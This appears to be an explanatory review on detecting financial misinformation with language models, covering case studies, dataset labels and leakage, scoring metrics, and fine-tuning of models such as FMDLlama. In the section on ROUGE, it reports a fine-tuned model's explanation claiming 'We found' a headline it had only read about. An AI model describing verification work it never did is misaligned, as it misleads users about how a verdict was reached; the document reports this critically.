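# Detecting Financial Misinformation with Language Models: Fine-Tuning, Evidence Retrieval and Multilingual Evaluation

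## What financial misinformation is and how detecting it is set up as a task

Financial misinformation is false or misleading information about money, assets, companies or markets that could lead someone to a costly decision, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Examples include an invented report of a factory accident and a promise of impossibly high returns. Fact-checkers and regulators have long dealt with such material by hand. Recently, researchers have tried to automate part of this work with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model receives a claim and returns a verdict of true or false, sometimes with reasons. It is hard to judge how well this works without first deciding what counts as false and how to count mistakes.

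### Two cases

On 23 April 2013, hackers broke into the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, and posted a false report that two explosions had hit the White House and that Barack Obama, then the president, was hurt. ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) reports that the tweet appeared at 1:07 p.m. and was retweeted about 4,000 times in the quarter of an hour before Twitter suspended the account. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell about 1%, from 14,697 to 14,554, and quickly recovered, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). Oil and government bonds also moved briefly, according to that day's market report by the Associated Press (2013). The AP denied the story at 1:12. The message never ran on the agency's own news wire, according to DW's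 *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*, so anyone with the wire open had reason to doubt it immediately.

In the other, smaller case, a program wrote the false text. On 3 August 2026 the Sichuan office of China's securities regulator published a penalty against Sun Zheyuan, a private investor in his twenties. The China Securities Journal (中国证券报) article *用AI编造“小作文”，监管出手重罚* (2026) follows the decision closely. On the afternoon of 28 November 2023, Sun posted four similar articles on a Baidu publishing platform, which said that a boiler failure had stopped a company's production of soda ash, a raw material for glass, for at least half a year. Two evenings later he posted thirteen more in 42 minutes, which said that an earthquake had damaged the plant. Sun had given internet rumours to an AI tool and published its output. He was trading soda ash futures (contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later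 date) at the time and made about 85,000 yuan. The regulator confiscated the profit and fined him a further 400,000 yuan.

By the day after each batch, the articles had fewer than 9,000 reads in all, and Sun argued that they had no real effect on the market. The regulator gave two answers that apply whether or not the articles moved the price of soda ash: he had disrupted the normal flow of information, and any profit from futures trading during the period counts as illegal gain.

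### Where the definitions differ

Papers on detection define financial misinformation slightly differently. In *FinVet*, Araya and Liao (2025) describe a checking system that combines language models with a search of published fact-checks. They define financial misinformation as false or misleading information on economic or financial matters that "can influence investor decisions, market behavior, or regulatory outcomes". In *Same Claim, Different Judgment*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) present MFMD-Scen, a test that gives models the same claims in four languages. They ask whether the information involves money, assets, transactions or promised gain, and whether it "may induce financially consequential behavior or expose individuals to economic loss".

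FinVet's definition emphasizes markets, while MFMD-Scen's emphasizes the person who might lose money. The difference shows in a text message about free AirPods in an Amazon raffle, one of the claims that Rangapur, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected from fact-checking sites in *FIN-FACT*. The message promises a gain and exposes the reader to a loss, so it easily fits MFMD-Scen's definition. It doesn't move any market, and FinVet's definition covers it only because Araya and Liao add that fraudulent schemes can count too.

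The AP tweet doesn't mention money, an asset or a company, so MFMD-Scen's definition excludes it, as does a strict reading of the definition at the head of this section. FinVet's definition includes it only if an attack on the White House is an economic matter. Yet Araya and Liao open their paper with this tweet, next to a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon. It seems best to treat such items as political falsehoods with financial effects. A detector trained on claims about taxes and company profits may have had no such items in its training data.

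*Investigating Online Financial Misinformation and Its Consequences* (Rangapur, Wang and Shu, 2023), a survey of the field, adds a condition that both papers lack, which is that the spreader must intend to manipulate markets, investors or financial systems for personal gain. This condition makes sense for assigning blame but is hard to use for detection. The same sentence would be misinformation when a manipulator posts it but not when a journalist repeats it in good faith, and a model that receives only the sentence cannot tell the two cases apart.

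### Hard cases at the boundary

Fraud is taking money by deceit, while misinformation is a kind of statement. A Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money, involves both, because its operator uses misinformation about returns to take investors' money. Rangapur and colleagues also list insider trading and identity theft as types of financial misinformation, which stretches the term too far. An insider trades on true, secret information, so there is no false claim to detect.

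Rumours are harder, because some of them turn out to be true. On the morning of 7 April 2025, posts on X claimed that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, had said President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for all countries except China. The television channel CNBC repeated the claim, then the news agency Reuters did too. Share values swung by 2.4 trillion dollars between 10:08 and 10:18, according to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025). The White House called the story fake news, and Czopek's fact-check for PolitiFact, *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause* (2025), rated the claim false on 8 April. On 9 April, Trump announced a 90-day pause on some tariffs, excluding China.

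PolitiFact was right to add a note and keep its rating, because the claim it had rated was about Hassett's words. When a Fox News host asked Hassett about a pause, he replied only that the president would decide, and nothing that happened on 9 April changed that. Miller (2025), in *NO EVIDENCE Trump Was Prepared To Pause Tariffs On All But China*, judged a slightly different claim, that there was credible information behind the report of Trump considering a pause, and relied on the White House denial. Later events do matter for that claim. As Sherman (2025) recalls in *Trump said he wasn’t looking at pausing tariffs*, Trump said on 7 April that "we're not looking at that", but he paused tariffs two days later. The denial now looks like weak evidence of what he was considering, and "not enough information" would have been the safer label for a claim about his thinking. The verdict depends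 on which claim the checker writes down, since a post that simply predicted a pause would have come true.

Nobody can check a forecast on the day it appears, and an honest forecast from sound data does not become misinformation if it later proves wrong. But a checker can judge any statement about the present that the forecast rests on. One claim in *FIN-FACT* links an American law, H.R. 2847, to a collapse of the dollar on 1 July 2014. The law contained tax credits for hiring and rules on foreign accounts, and nothing that would bring down a currency. The claim was therefore false from the start, and would have been false even if the dollar had fallen that day for another reason.

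"This share is too cheap" is neither true nor false, but much financial opinion also contains factual claims. In 2018 a pseudonymous article alleged that "310% of 2017 earnings could be made-up" at Farmland Partners, an American company, and the shares fell by about 40%. The company called the claims false. *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News* opens with this exchange. The word "could" makes the allegation sound like an opinion, but a reader with the accounts can test it. The people behind the article had bet beforehand that the share price would fall, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2025).

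A statement can be true and still mislead. In March 2026 the Jiangsu office of China's securities regulator moved to penalise Shuangliang Eco-Energy Systems over a social media post about overseas orders connected with SpaceX. Shi (2026), in *Strict curbs on misleading info to guard investors*, puts the penalty at 13 million yuan. According to GMT8 Press' *Sorlite Energy* (2026), the regulator objected that the post left out the value of the orders, the uncertainty of the business, and the fact that Shuangliang supplied SpaceX only indirectly and was not the only supplier. Chinese law bans both false and misleading information, as the National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) points out in a commentary on the Sun case, *3年前用AI编造“小作文”获利8.5万，“95后”投资者被罚没48.5万* (2026). A similar statement appears in detection research, where Araya and Liao quote the figure that the AP tweet "wiped out $130 billion from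 the stock market". That may be a fair estimate of the dip at its lowest point, but a reader who saw only that figure would think the money stayed lost. The definition counts such a statement as misinformation if it could lead to a costly decision, but a model that checks each sentence literally would label it true.

Chatbot errors, usually called hallucinations, are a separate problem. If a chatbot gives one user an invented dividend figure, the answering system is at fault, but nobody has yet circulated a claim for a detector to judge. The two problems overlap when someone publishes the answer. Jiang (2026), in *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content*, reports that a woman in Sichuan was punished for posting as news a story, unrelated to finance, that the chatbot Doubao had made up. 每日经济新闻 warns of the reverse, that false articles can enter the material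 a chatbot draws on and reappear in its answers to investors.

### How far such falsehoods move prices

The best evidence concerns paid promotion of small American companies. In *Fake News*, Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2019) studied 171 articles about 47 companies, all from an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In the three days after a fake article, trading volume in the company's shares rose by over 50% relative to genuine articles on the same sites, and the share's own price swings grew by roughly 40%. Share prices of the smallest tenth of companies rose by an average of 8% over six months, then lost all of that gain over a year and ended 2.5% down. In a wider set of articles sorted by an algorithm, there was no effect on large companies' share prices.

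*Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023), the published version of the work, focuses more on what happened after the SEC announced the fraud. Small investors traded less on all news from these sites, including legitimate news, and trading volume in small firms fell by 23.5%.

Readers seem to have trouble telling fake financial articles from genuine ones. *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, a study of the investment site Seeking Alpha, found no evidence that commenters could detect the fakes, and only a modest ability among the site's editors. *Does fake news move the stock market* (2018), a summary of research on fake articles in the trade publication Advisor Perspectives, says the market "discounted the fake news" because the price reaction did not differ statistically from the reaction in a matched control group. This conclusion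 does not follow, because if the control group consists of genuine articles, an equal reaction means that investors gave the fakes as much credit as real news, unless neither kind moved prices.

This evidence doesn't show what share of falsehoods move a price. The studies report averages over articles that an investigation happened to catch, and the AP tweet and the tariff post are well known because they moved the whole market for some minutes.

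### The parts of the task

A large language model is a program whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these by training the program to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. After each round of predictions, a procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the words that actually appear in the text more probable. Further training makes the model follow instructions. The finished model takes in text and continues it piece by piece. The information it can reproduce about a company is spread across its parameters, not stored in a table it can consult, and includes nothing later than the training text.

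The **claim** is the statement or passage whose truth the model has to judge. **Evidence** is text, tables or images outside the claim that support or refute it. The **verdict** is the label the model gives, which can be true, false or, in some datasets, not enough information. In the simplest version, as Liu and colleagues formally define it, the verdict on a claim c is the label l in L = {True, False} with the highest P(l | c), the probability the model assigns to l given c. With evidence e, the probability becomes P(l | c, e). Many systems also produce an **explanation**, a few sentences giving reasons for the verdict. FinVet returns a label with its evidence, the source of that evidence and a confidence score.

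In the earthquake articles, the claim is that an earthquake had damaged the soda ash plant. The evidence is the company's reply to investors on 1 December 2023 that production at the site was normal. 安 (2026), in *四川一男子2年前用AI编造“小作文”被追查*, found this reply on the investor question platform. The verdict is therefore "false". But the articles appeared on the evening of 30 November, before the company replied, so a careful checker that night could only have answered "not enough information".

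A model can judge some claims only by checking them against evidence. 王 (2026), in *重罚！用AI批量编造“小作文”获利八万五*, describes an investor who in 2023 took a real news report about the regulation of iron ore, replaced the key words with "soda ash" and passed on the result as a policy rumour. He paid a fine of 200,000 yuan. Such a text reads like real news because nearly all of it is copied from a real report.

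To build and score a detector, researchers need claims that already have a recorded correct answer, called a **gold label**. They use some of these claims, the **training set**, to adjust the model and hold back the rest as the **test set**. They then score the model by comparing its verdicts on the test set with the gold labels. If test claims are also in the training data, the score partly measures how well the model remembers them.

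### The scores

Suppose the detector's job is to find false claims. Every verdict then falls into one of four groups: false claims that it labels false (true positives, TP), true claims that it labels false (false positives, FP), false claims that it labels true (false negatives, FN) and true claims that it labels true (true negatives, TN). The usual scores are:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)
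- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- Macro-F1 = (F1 for label 1 + … + F1 for label K) / K, where K is the number of labels

Precision is the share of claims flagged as false that really are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the detector flags. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. When a paper reports only "F1", the term can mean the F1 of a single label, macro-F1, or an average weighted by how common each label is, and these can differ widely.

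The English claims in MFMD-Scen show why the choice of score matters. Of the 144 claims, 121 are false and 23 are true. The table compares a program that labels every claim false with a hypothetical detector that correctly labels 100 of the false claims and 15 of the true ones.

| | Always "false" | Imaginary detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 79.9% |
| Precision, label "false" | 84.0% | 92.6% |
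| Recall, label "false" | 100% | 82.6% |
| F1, label "false" | 0.913 | 0.873 |
| F1, label "true" | 0 | 0.508 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.457 | 0.691 |

The program that labels claims without reading them has the highest accuracy and the highest F1 for false claims. Its weakness is visible only in the rows for metrics that give weight to true claims.

### Base rates

A test set is also a poor guide to how many of a detector's alarms would be correct in use, because that depends on the base rate, the share of items that are false. If 1 in 100 of 10,000 posts is false, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both false and true posts will catch 95 of the 100 false posts. It will also flag 5% of the 9,900 true posts, or 495. Of its 590 alarms, 95 are correct, about 16%.

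If b is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate (the share of true items that the detector flags), then precision is rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

The 95% figure is realistic. The winning entry in a 2026 competition on financial claims reached 95.4% accuracy on the public test set (*Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*, 2026). The base rate is much less certain. Kogan and colleagues flagged 2.8% of articles on two investment sites as fake, using a deliberately cautious algorithm that left most articles unclassified. If 2.8% of articles were fake, about 35% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. On the MFMD-Scen claims, the large majority of which are false, 99% of its alarms would be correct.

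Whether 16% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged posts. A human reviewer can read 590 posts instead of 10,000 and still find 95 of the 100 false ones, but a platform that deletes every flagged post removes 495 true ones. For at least half the alarms to be correct at a base rate of 1 in 100 and 95% recall, the detector could flag no more than about 1% of true posts, compared with 5% in the example.

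## What the word "false" means in the English datasets

A detector learns to reproduce its gold labels, whatever they record. *Fake News Detection on Social Media* (2017), an early survey, describes a dataset whose labels came from BS Detector, a program that flags dubious web pages, without proper checks by human experts. A model trained on that dataset learns to imitate BS Detector, including its mistakes. Newer datasets can have the same problem. *Multimodal Dataset for Investment-Related Deceptive Content Detection on Social Platforms* merges labels from several existing sources and warns users not to read them as "verified ground-truth investment scam status".

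### Four sources of labels

The gold labels in the English datasets depend on a fact-checker's verdict, the kind of outlet that published the text, whether the text agrees with a company document, or whether someone deliberately altered a true text to make it. The first example in the table comes from Fin-Fact, and the others are invented.

| Source of the label | Example | What the label cannot show |
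|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker's verdict | A fact-checker rejects "Because of Obamacare, Medicare is going broke", so the label is "false" | How a model would do on claims that fact-checkers never pick |
| Kind of outlet | Reuters published the article, so the label is "real" | Whether this particular article is accurate |
| Agreement with a company document | The annual report gives a profit of $40 million and the claim gives $50 million, so the label is "refuted" | Whether the annual report is honest |
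| Deliberate alteration | A researcher changes "sales rose" to "sales fell" in a published article, so the new version is "false" | Whether the original article was right |

A fact-checker's verdict comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "false", because someone has looked for evidence about that specific claim. But fact-checkers mostly pick claims that are already spreading and look doubtful, so a dataset of their verdicts will contain few routine true statements, such as dividend announcements. A detector in daily use would process such statements constantly.

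Labeling articles by outlet takes little work, since one decision about a website covers thousands of articles, but it can mislabel individual ones. *Dac-Fake* (2025) reports that the ISOT dataset, a general news collection that many detection papers use, has 21,417 "real" articles from Reuters and 23,481 "fake" ones from sites that PolitiFact and Wikipedia had listed as unreliable. Under this rule, the false Hassett story that Reuters repeated in April 2025 would count as real news, and an accurate football result on a listed site would count as fake.

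When articles are labelled by outlet, a model can also get the label right without judging whether the article is true. *FakeSwarm* (2023) reports that ISOT texts beginning with "Reuters" were always real, so that one word was enough to classify them, and it deletes the source from each text. The subject headings alone also reveal the label, although the paper treats them as harmless. It lists real articles under "Politics News" or "World News", and fake ones under six other headings, such as "Politics" and "US News".

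Checking a claim against a company document, as in *FinDVer* (2024), works well for misquoted figures but fails when the company's own figures are wrong. If a company has inflated its sales, a claim that repeats the inflated number is labelled "entailed", meaning that the document supports it, while a claim that gives the correct number is labelled "refuted".

When researchers deliberately alter a text, they know exactly what they changed. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026) presents RFC-Bench, which pairs Yahoo Finance articles with altered copies, and *FISCAL* generates artificial claims and documents to train a checker. Some real falsehoods also start as altered text, such as the iron ore report that a Chinese investor turned into a rumour about soda ash. But an altered copy is false only if the original was true, and researchers' changes may not resemble those that manipulators make.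 The categories also overlap. FinDVer's annotators, for example, made the refuted claims by altering supported ones, as Liu and colleagues explain in the MFMD-Scen paper.

### Fin-Fact

Fin-Fact takes its labels from fact-checkers. Rangapur and colleagues collected claims from PolitiFact, Snopes and FactCheck.org, three American sites whose journalists had found them in speeches, public statements, news articles and social media posts. The researchers used keywords for subjects such as investment, taxation and corporate finance to select the financial claims. They then removed emojis, double quotation marks and web formatting, corrected spelling and standardised capitalisation. This makes the text easier to process but removes some of the oddities that help people recognise scam messages.

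Each record has about a dozen fields. An example in the paper looks like this, with some fields shortened:

- **Claim:** "Did Biden Call for an 'End to Shareholder Capitalism'?"
- **Author and date:** Dan MacGuill, 6 August 2020
- **Summary** (the field's name is "sci-digest"): Facebook memes "misrepresented the position" that Biden took in a speech
- **Justification:** a passage that begins with readers asking Snopes to investigate
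- **Evidence:** further text on the claim, which in the full dataset comes with links to sources
- **Image:** a link to a picture, which in the full dataset comes with a caption
- **Issues:** debt
- **Label:** false

The paper describes the author field as the source of the claim, but MacGuill is the Snopes journalist who checked it. The date also seems to be that of the fact-check, since the memes were already circulating in July. Anyone who used these fields to judge who made a claim or when would get the wrong answer.

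The image field holds a web link, so users have to fetch each picture separately. Some pictures contain the fact-checker's verdict. For example, the picture of the text message about free AirPods has a "SCAM" watermark. Rangapur and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4V on this example, and the watermark was one of the reasons in its explanation for answering "false", though it misidentified the watermark as a warning from the phone's security system.

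Descriptions of the Fin-Fact dataset differ on its size. In their paper, Rangapur and colleagues count 3,369 claims, of which 1,462 are false (43%), 1,262 are true (37%) and 645 are labelled "not enough information" (19%). Araya and Liao also count 3,369, but with 1,492 false (44%), 1,275 true (38%) and 602 "not enough information" (18%). If these are the same claims, at least 43 of them have different labels in the two counts, and neither paper explains why. Rangapur and colleagues put the total at 3,562 in the project's code repository, while their page for the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has 3,121. Two papers that report a score on Fin-Fact may therefore have used different claims or labels.

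The meaning of "not enough information" is also unclear here. Rangapur and colleagues define it as insufficient evidence to decide, but PolitiFact rates claims on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire", and none of those ratings means that the evidence is insufficient. The paper doesn't explain how six ratings became three labels. If "half true" claims were labelled "not enough information", that label covers both claims that nobody could settle and claims that a journalist found partly right. A model that answered "false" to a misleading half-truth would then be marked wrong for a defensible answer.

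### Headlines in place of claims

When Liu and colleagues built MFMD-Scen from the Snopes part of Fin-Fact, they also found that the "claims" were article titles, many of them questions or incomplete statements. A question is neither true nor false, so the label applies to a statement that the record may not contain. The standard prompt in the Fin-Fact paper begins with "Is it true that" and then gives the claim, so the Biden record produces "Is it true that Did Biden Call for…". A small model may not interpret this wording correctly, though a more capable one can.

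The form of a claim could hint at its verdict. Snopes titles are often questions, while PolitiFact claims are mostly statements, so a question suggests Snopes. The MFMD-Scen claims all come from Snopes, and most are false. If the Snopes claims in Fin-Fact are also mostly false, a fine-tuned model could score higher by answering "false" whenever a claim has a question mark. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would only require counting the labels for each site.

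Liu and colleagues followed the dataset's links back to Snopes and collected the original claims. Even these claims sometimes differ from what readers saw. One claim in MFMD-Scen is that a post in March 2024 "accurately reported" that the actor Sylvester Stallone had turned down a $100 million deal with the beer brand Bud Light. Readers of the post saw a story about Stallone, which the fact-checker turned into a claim about the post's accuracy.

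### How many of the claims are financial

The keyword search picked up claims that have nothing to do with finance. The Fin-Fact paper includes a question about a Missouri billboard that showed President Trump with a Gospel quotation, and another about former president Jimmy Carter helping to build low-cost housing despite an eye injury. Perhaps "low-cost" matched a keyword in the Carter question, but the billboard question has no obvious match.

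For the MFMD-Scen project, Liu and colleagues combined the Snopes claims from Fin-Fact with newer Snopes items found using financial keywords. Two annotators sorted the 1,788 claims by hand and found that only 502 (28%) were financial. The rejected items included a claim that the actor Danny Trejo had died and one about a photograph of a bare-chested Mike Pence.

The annotators followed broad guidelines, which accepted anything related to consumption, donations or taxes and gave as a positive example a claim about the fortune that Monica Lewinsky left behind. They agreed with each other on 99.6% of items, so the result doesn't depend on a few borderline decisions. The 28% covers only claims from Snopes, which checks many kinds of viral story, so it doesn't apply to Fin-Fact as a whole. Liu and colleagues also don't separate the Fin-Fact items from the newer ones. Claims from PolitiFact are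 probably more often about taxes and budgets.

Even those claims may have little bearing on anyone's financial decisions. One is that Trump said "Let it go" about the American car industry during the 2008 recession. It concerns the economy, but believing it would probably affect someone's vote rather than their investments. By contrast, someone who believed the claim that H.R. 2847 would bring down the dollar might have sold dollars. Fin-Fact has no field that separates these two kinds of claim, so a model can score well mainly by knowing American politics.

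### When the prompt contains the answer

Many tests on Fin-Fact give the model more than the claim. In *FMDLlama*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama models on Fin-Fact and one other dataset. Their prompt for Fin-Fact contains the claim, "claim summaries" and "contextual information". The last two correspond to Fin-Fact's summary and justification fields, which both come from the article in which the fact-checker announced the verdict. The justification in the Biden record, for example, begins with readers asking Snopes to investigate.

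This is leakage, because the model's input contains information about the answer. In the Biden record, the summary states that the memes misrepresented him. Another record in the paper by Rangapur and colleagues has the claim "Video shows that George Soros is going bankrupt", and its justification begins "We found no news reports that he's heading into bankruptcy". A model with no information about Soros beyond this record could label the claim correctly, because it only has to understand someone else's judgment of the claim.

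Some records don't reveal the verdict. The justification for the claim about the car industry reports what Hillary Clinton told a rally in Detroit, but doesn't settle whether she was right. Neither paper gives the number of records that reveal the verdict, as the Soros record does, so it is unknown how common they are.

A rough comparison suggests that supplying the summary and context has a large effect on accuracy. Araya and Liao asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022–23, to judge Fin-Fact claims without retrieved evidence, and it was right 50% of the time. In the *FMDLlama* tests, ChatGPT received the summary and context and was right 72.7% of the time. Liu and colleagues say it had 170 billion parameters, which suggests that it was also GPT-3.5. The two teams used different prompts and test claims, so the supplied text may not account for the whole gap of 23 percentage points.

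A better test would give one model three versions of each example: the claim alone, the claim with the context, and the context without the claim. If the model did well without the claim, the answer would have to be coming from the context.

A good system should find and use a fact-check if one exists, so supplying one is not wrong in itself. But the resulting score applies only to claims that someone has already checked, and a false report does much of its damage before then. For example, no fact-check existed on the evening Sun Zheyuan posted his earthquake articles.

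The leak also affects explanations. Liu and colleagues score explanations against a reference that comes from the same fact-check article as the context, so a model can raise its score by copying phrases from the prompt without checking the claim.

### FinGuard

The other dataset in *FMDLlama* is Financial Truth Guard, or FinGuard, which Araya and Liao credit to C. G. Martin and date to 2021. Liu and colleagues describe it as a resource for predicting whether news articles contain misleading or fake information about financial markets. They took 2,500 real and 2,500 fake items from it, using 2,900 for training, 600 for validation (checking progress during development) and 1,500 for testing. The prompt contains only the item's text, so the model has no fact-checker's summary to copy from.

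Liu and colleagues do not explain how Martin gathered the items or who decided which ones were fake. The label "fake" could therefore reflect a fact-checker's verdict, a website's reputation or something else. They also print too little of the data for readers to tell how many items are really about finance.

The scores suggest that FinGuard's labels follow a simpler pattern than whether an item is true. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, reached 99.6% accuracy on FinGuard after fine-tuning, against 68.2% on Fin-Fact. FMDLlama reached 99.5% on FinGuard, while ChatGPT, which had no training on the dataset, reached 68.0%. RoBERTa cannot look anything up, and many false financial reports read exactly like true ones, so it is unlikely to have recognised falsehood almost perfectly. The real and fake items probably differ in some regular way, such as style, length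 or subject, which a model can learn from a few thousand examples but ChatGPT had no chance to learn. The word "Reuters" at the start of the ISOT articles is one such difference.

This is a guess, since the origin of the items is unknown, but it is easy to test. Someone could fine-tune RoBERTa on FinGuard and then have it classify true and false articles on the same subjects from the same outlets. If its accuracy fell to near 50%, that would mean it had learned to recognise sources rather than falsehoods.

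## Fine-tuning a model to give verdicts and explanations

RoBERTa's near-perfect score on FinGuard came from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. Most systems built for financial misinformation depend on fine-tuning. It usually raises scores on claims that resemble the training data, but few researchers have checked whether the tuned models do better on anything else, and their results are mixed.

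### Instruction tuning

RoBERTa outputs only a label. A large language model outputs text, so its training examples have to be text too. In instruction tuning, each example consists of an instruction, an input and the desired answer. One false claim in Fin-Fact is that Texas "will have more money in reserve than the other 49 states combined". In the format that Liu and colleagues used for FMDLlama, it becomes:

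- **Instruction:** decide whether the claim is false, true or lacks enough information, and explain why, in a set format
- **Input:** the claim, the fact-checker's summary and the context
- **Answer:** "Prediction: 0. False", then the explanation recorded in the dataset

Call the instruction and input together q, and the desired answer r. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability it gives to the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

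log P(r | q) = Σⱼ log P(rⱼ | q, r₁ … rⱼ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters φ to make this quantity as large as possible over all the examples i in all the tasks t. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MFMDQwen*, write the objective for a later multilingual model as:

max over φ of Σₜ Σᵢ log P_φ(rᵢᵗ | qᵢᵗ)

Suppose the untuned model gives "False" a probability of 0.3 where the verdict belongs. The natural logarithm of 0.3 is −1.20. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the logarithm rises to −0.11, which adds about 1.1 to the total log-probability. The claim's tokens don't count towards this total, so the model learns to answer claims rather than write them.

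To train a model on several tasks at once, researchers pool the examples, and each example's instruction specifies the task. In a Fin-Fact answer with 150 tokens of explanation, the verdict contributes about one in 150 terms of the loss, and the formula gives that term no extra weight. Training therefore mostly teaches the model to write explanations in the style of a fact-checker.

### Low-rank adaptation

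Training all the parameters of a large model takes a lot of memory. AdamW, the usual algorithm for adjusting them, stores two running averages for each one. Together with the parameters and their gradients, these averages commonly take up about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes for a model with eight billion parameters.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs far less, because it freezes the original parameters and trains only a small addition. Much of a language model consists of matrices, large grids of numbers by which the model multiplies its input. LoRA replaces a matrix W, with d rows and k columns, by

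W′ = W + (α / r) B A

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a fixed scaling factor. The number r, called the rank, is small. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model from 2024, has 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Full fine-tuning of one such matrix trains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. With r = 16, LoRA trains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, which is 0.8% as many. This value of r is realistic; *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) uses it, with α = 32, for a general fact-checking model. After training, a developer can add the correction to W permanently, so the finished model runs no slower than the original.

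### FMDLlama

Liu and colleagues built FMDLlama from the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B, and a weaker version from Llama 2. They don't mention LoRA, and their two 80-gigabyte graphics processors have about as much memory as full fine-tuning would need. They added 1,562 claims from Fin-Fact to the 2,900 FinGuard training items, and set aside another 391 claims for validation and 1,304 for testing. The model went through the training data three times in batches of 128, which makes only about 105 adjustments in total. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was one millionth.

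The OpenAI models in the comparison date from 2023 and 2024 and had no training on either dataset.

| Model | Fin-Fact accuracy | Fin-Fact macro-F1 | Fin-Fact ROUGE-1 | FinGuard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | 64.5% | 0.538 | 0.211 | 56.0% |
| RoBERTa, tuned | 68.2% | 0.566 | – | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 0.628 | 0.286 | 77.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 72.7% | 0.638 | 0.264 | 68.0% |
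| FMDLlama | 73.6% | 0.667 | 0.452 | 99.5% |

Tuning clearly helped on Fin-Fact, where FMDLlama labelled about 119 more claims correctly than the untuned Llama. It labelled about 12 more correctly than GPT-3.5-turbo, a gap of 0.9 percentage points that could easily be chance. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n claims is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.736 × 0.264 / 1,304), or about 1.2 points. Because both models judged the same claims, the standard error of the gap depends on how often only one of them was right. If that happened on a fifth of the claims, the standard error of the gap would also be about 1.2 points. For verdicts on Fin-Fact, the evidence supports only a tie with GPT-3.5-turbo, although Liu and colleagues conclude that FMDLlama "has surpassed" OpenAI's models.

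Surprisingly, GPT-4o got 48 fewer claims right than GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and generally weaker model. The unclear meaning of the "not enough information" label in Fin-Fact may be part of the reason. A tuned model learns from hundreds of examples which claims receive that label, while an untuned model can only infer this from the label's name. A fairer comparison would include some labelled examples in the general model's prompt.

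The FinGuard scores show how much the format of a reply can matter. GPT-4o has an accuracy of 77.2% but a macro-F1 of 0.506. In a test set with equal numbers of real and fake items, average recall should equal accuracy, but GPT-4o's average recall is 0.511, almost exactly two-thirds of its accuracy. This would happen if the scoring program treated unusable replies as a third label with a recall of zero and averaged over all three labels. If so, a few badly formatted replies lowered GPT-4o's score by a third.

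### What ROUGE measures

FMDLlama's biggest lead over the OpenAI models on Fin-Fact is in its explanations, which Liu and colleagues score with ROUGE. ROUGE-1 counts the words the model's explanation shares with a reference explanation. Precision is this count divided by the length of the model's explanation, recall is the count divided by the length of the reference, and the score is usually the F1 of the two. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts.

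Word overlap doesn't measure whether an explanation is correct. Suppose the reference is "The company reported a profit of 40 million dollars in 2023". An explanation that replaces "profit" with "loss" shares ten of the eleven words and scores 0.91, though it reverses the meaning. "It earned $40m that year" is correct but scores 0. Liu and colleagues also report BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words and so gives some credit for paraphrase. FMDLlama's lead over GPT-4o is smaller on BERTScore, where FMDLlama scores 0.676 and GPT-4o scores 0.567.

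Reference explanations can be poor. Fin-Fact labels as true the claim that American tax rates were significantly higher in the 1940s, 1950s and 1960s. Its reference explanation, quoted in *Team FMD LLM at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task* (Kawamura, 2025), gives only the rates at the time of the fact-check, from 10% to 35%. A model that cited the top rate of 91% for most of the 1950s would give a much better reason but share few words with the reference.

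Training on such references also teaches the model to describe work it hasn't done. One example in the FMDLlama paper, unrelated to finance, asks whether a Florida man was arrested after throwing a Christmas tree at his wife. The model's explanation begins "We found that this was a real headline", although it was the fact-checkers who found the headline and the model only read their article.

### The 2025 challenge

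Several teams tuned models on the same data for the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge, whose results were published in January 2025 by a workshop on language technology in finance. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *FinNLP-FNP-LLMFinLegal-2025 Shared Task* that 32 teams registered and eight submitted papers. The organisers supplied about 1,950 claims from Fin-Fact for training and 1,304 for testing. They used a random 40% of the test claims for a public leaderboard and the other 60%, about 780 claims, for the final ranking.

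The overall score was the average of micro-F1 and ROUGE-1. Micro-F1 is the F1 score computed from the total true positives, false positives and false negatives across all labels. When each claim gets exactly one label, micro-F1 equals accuracy.

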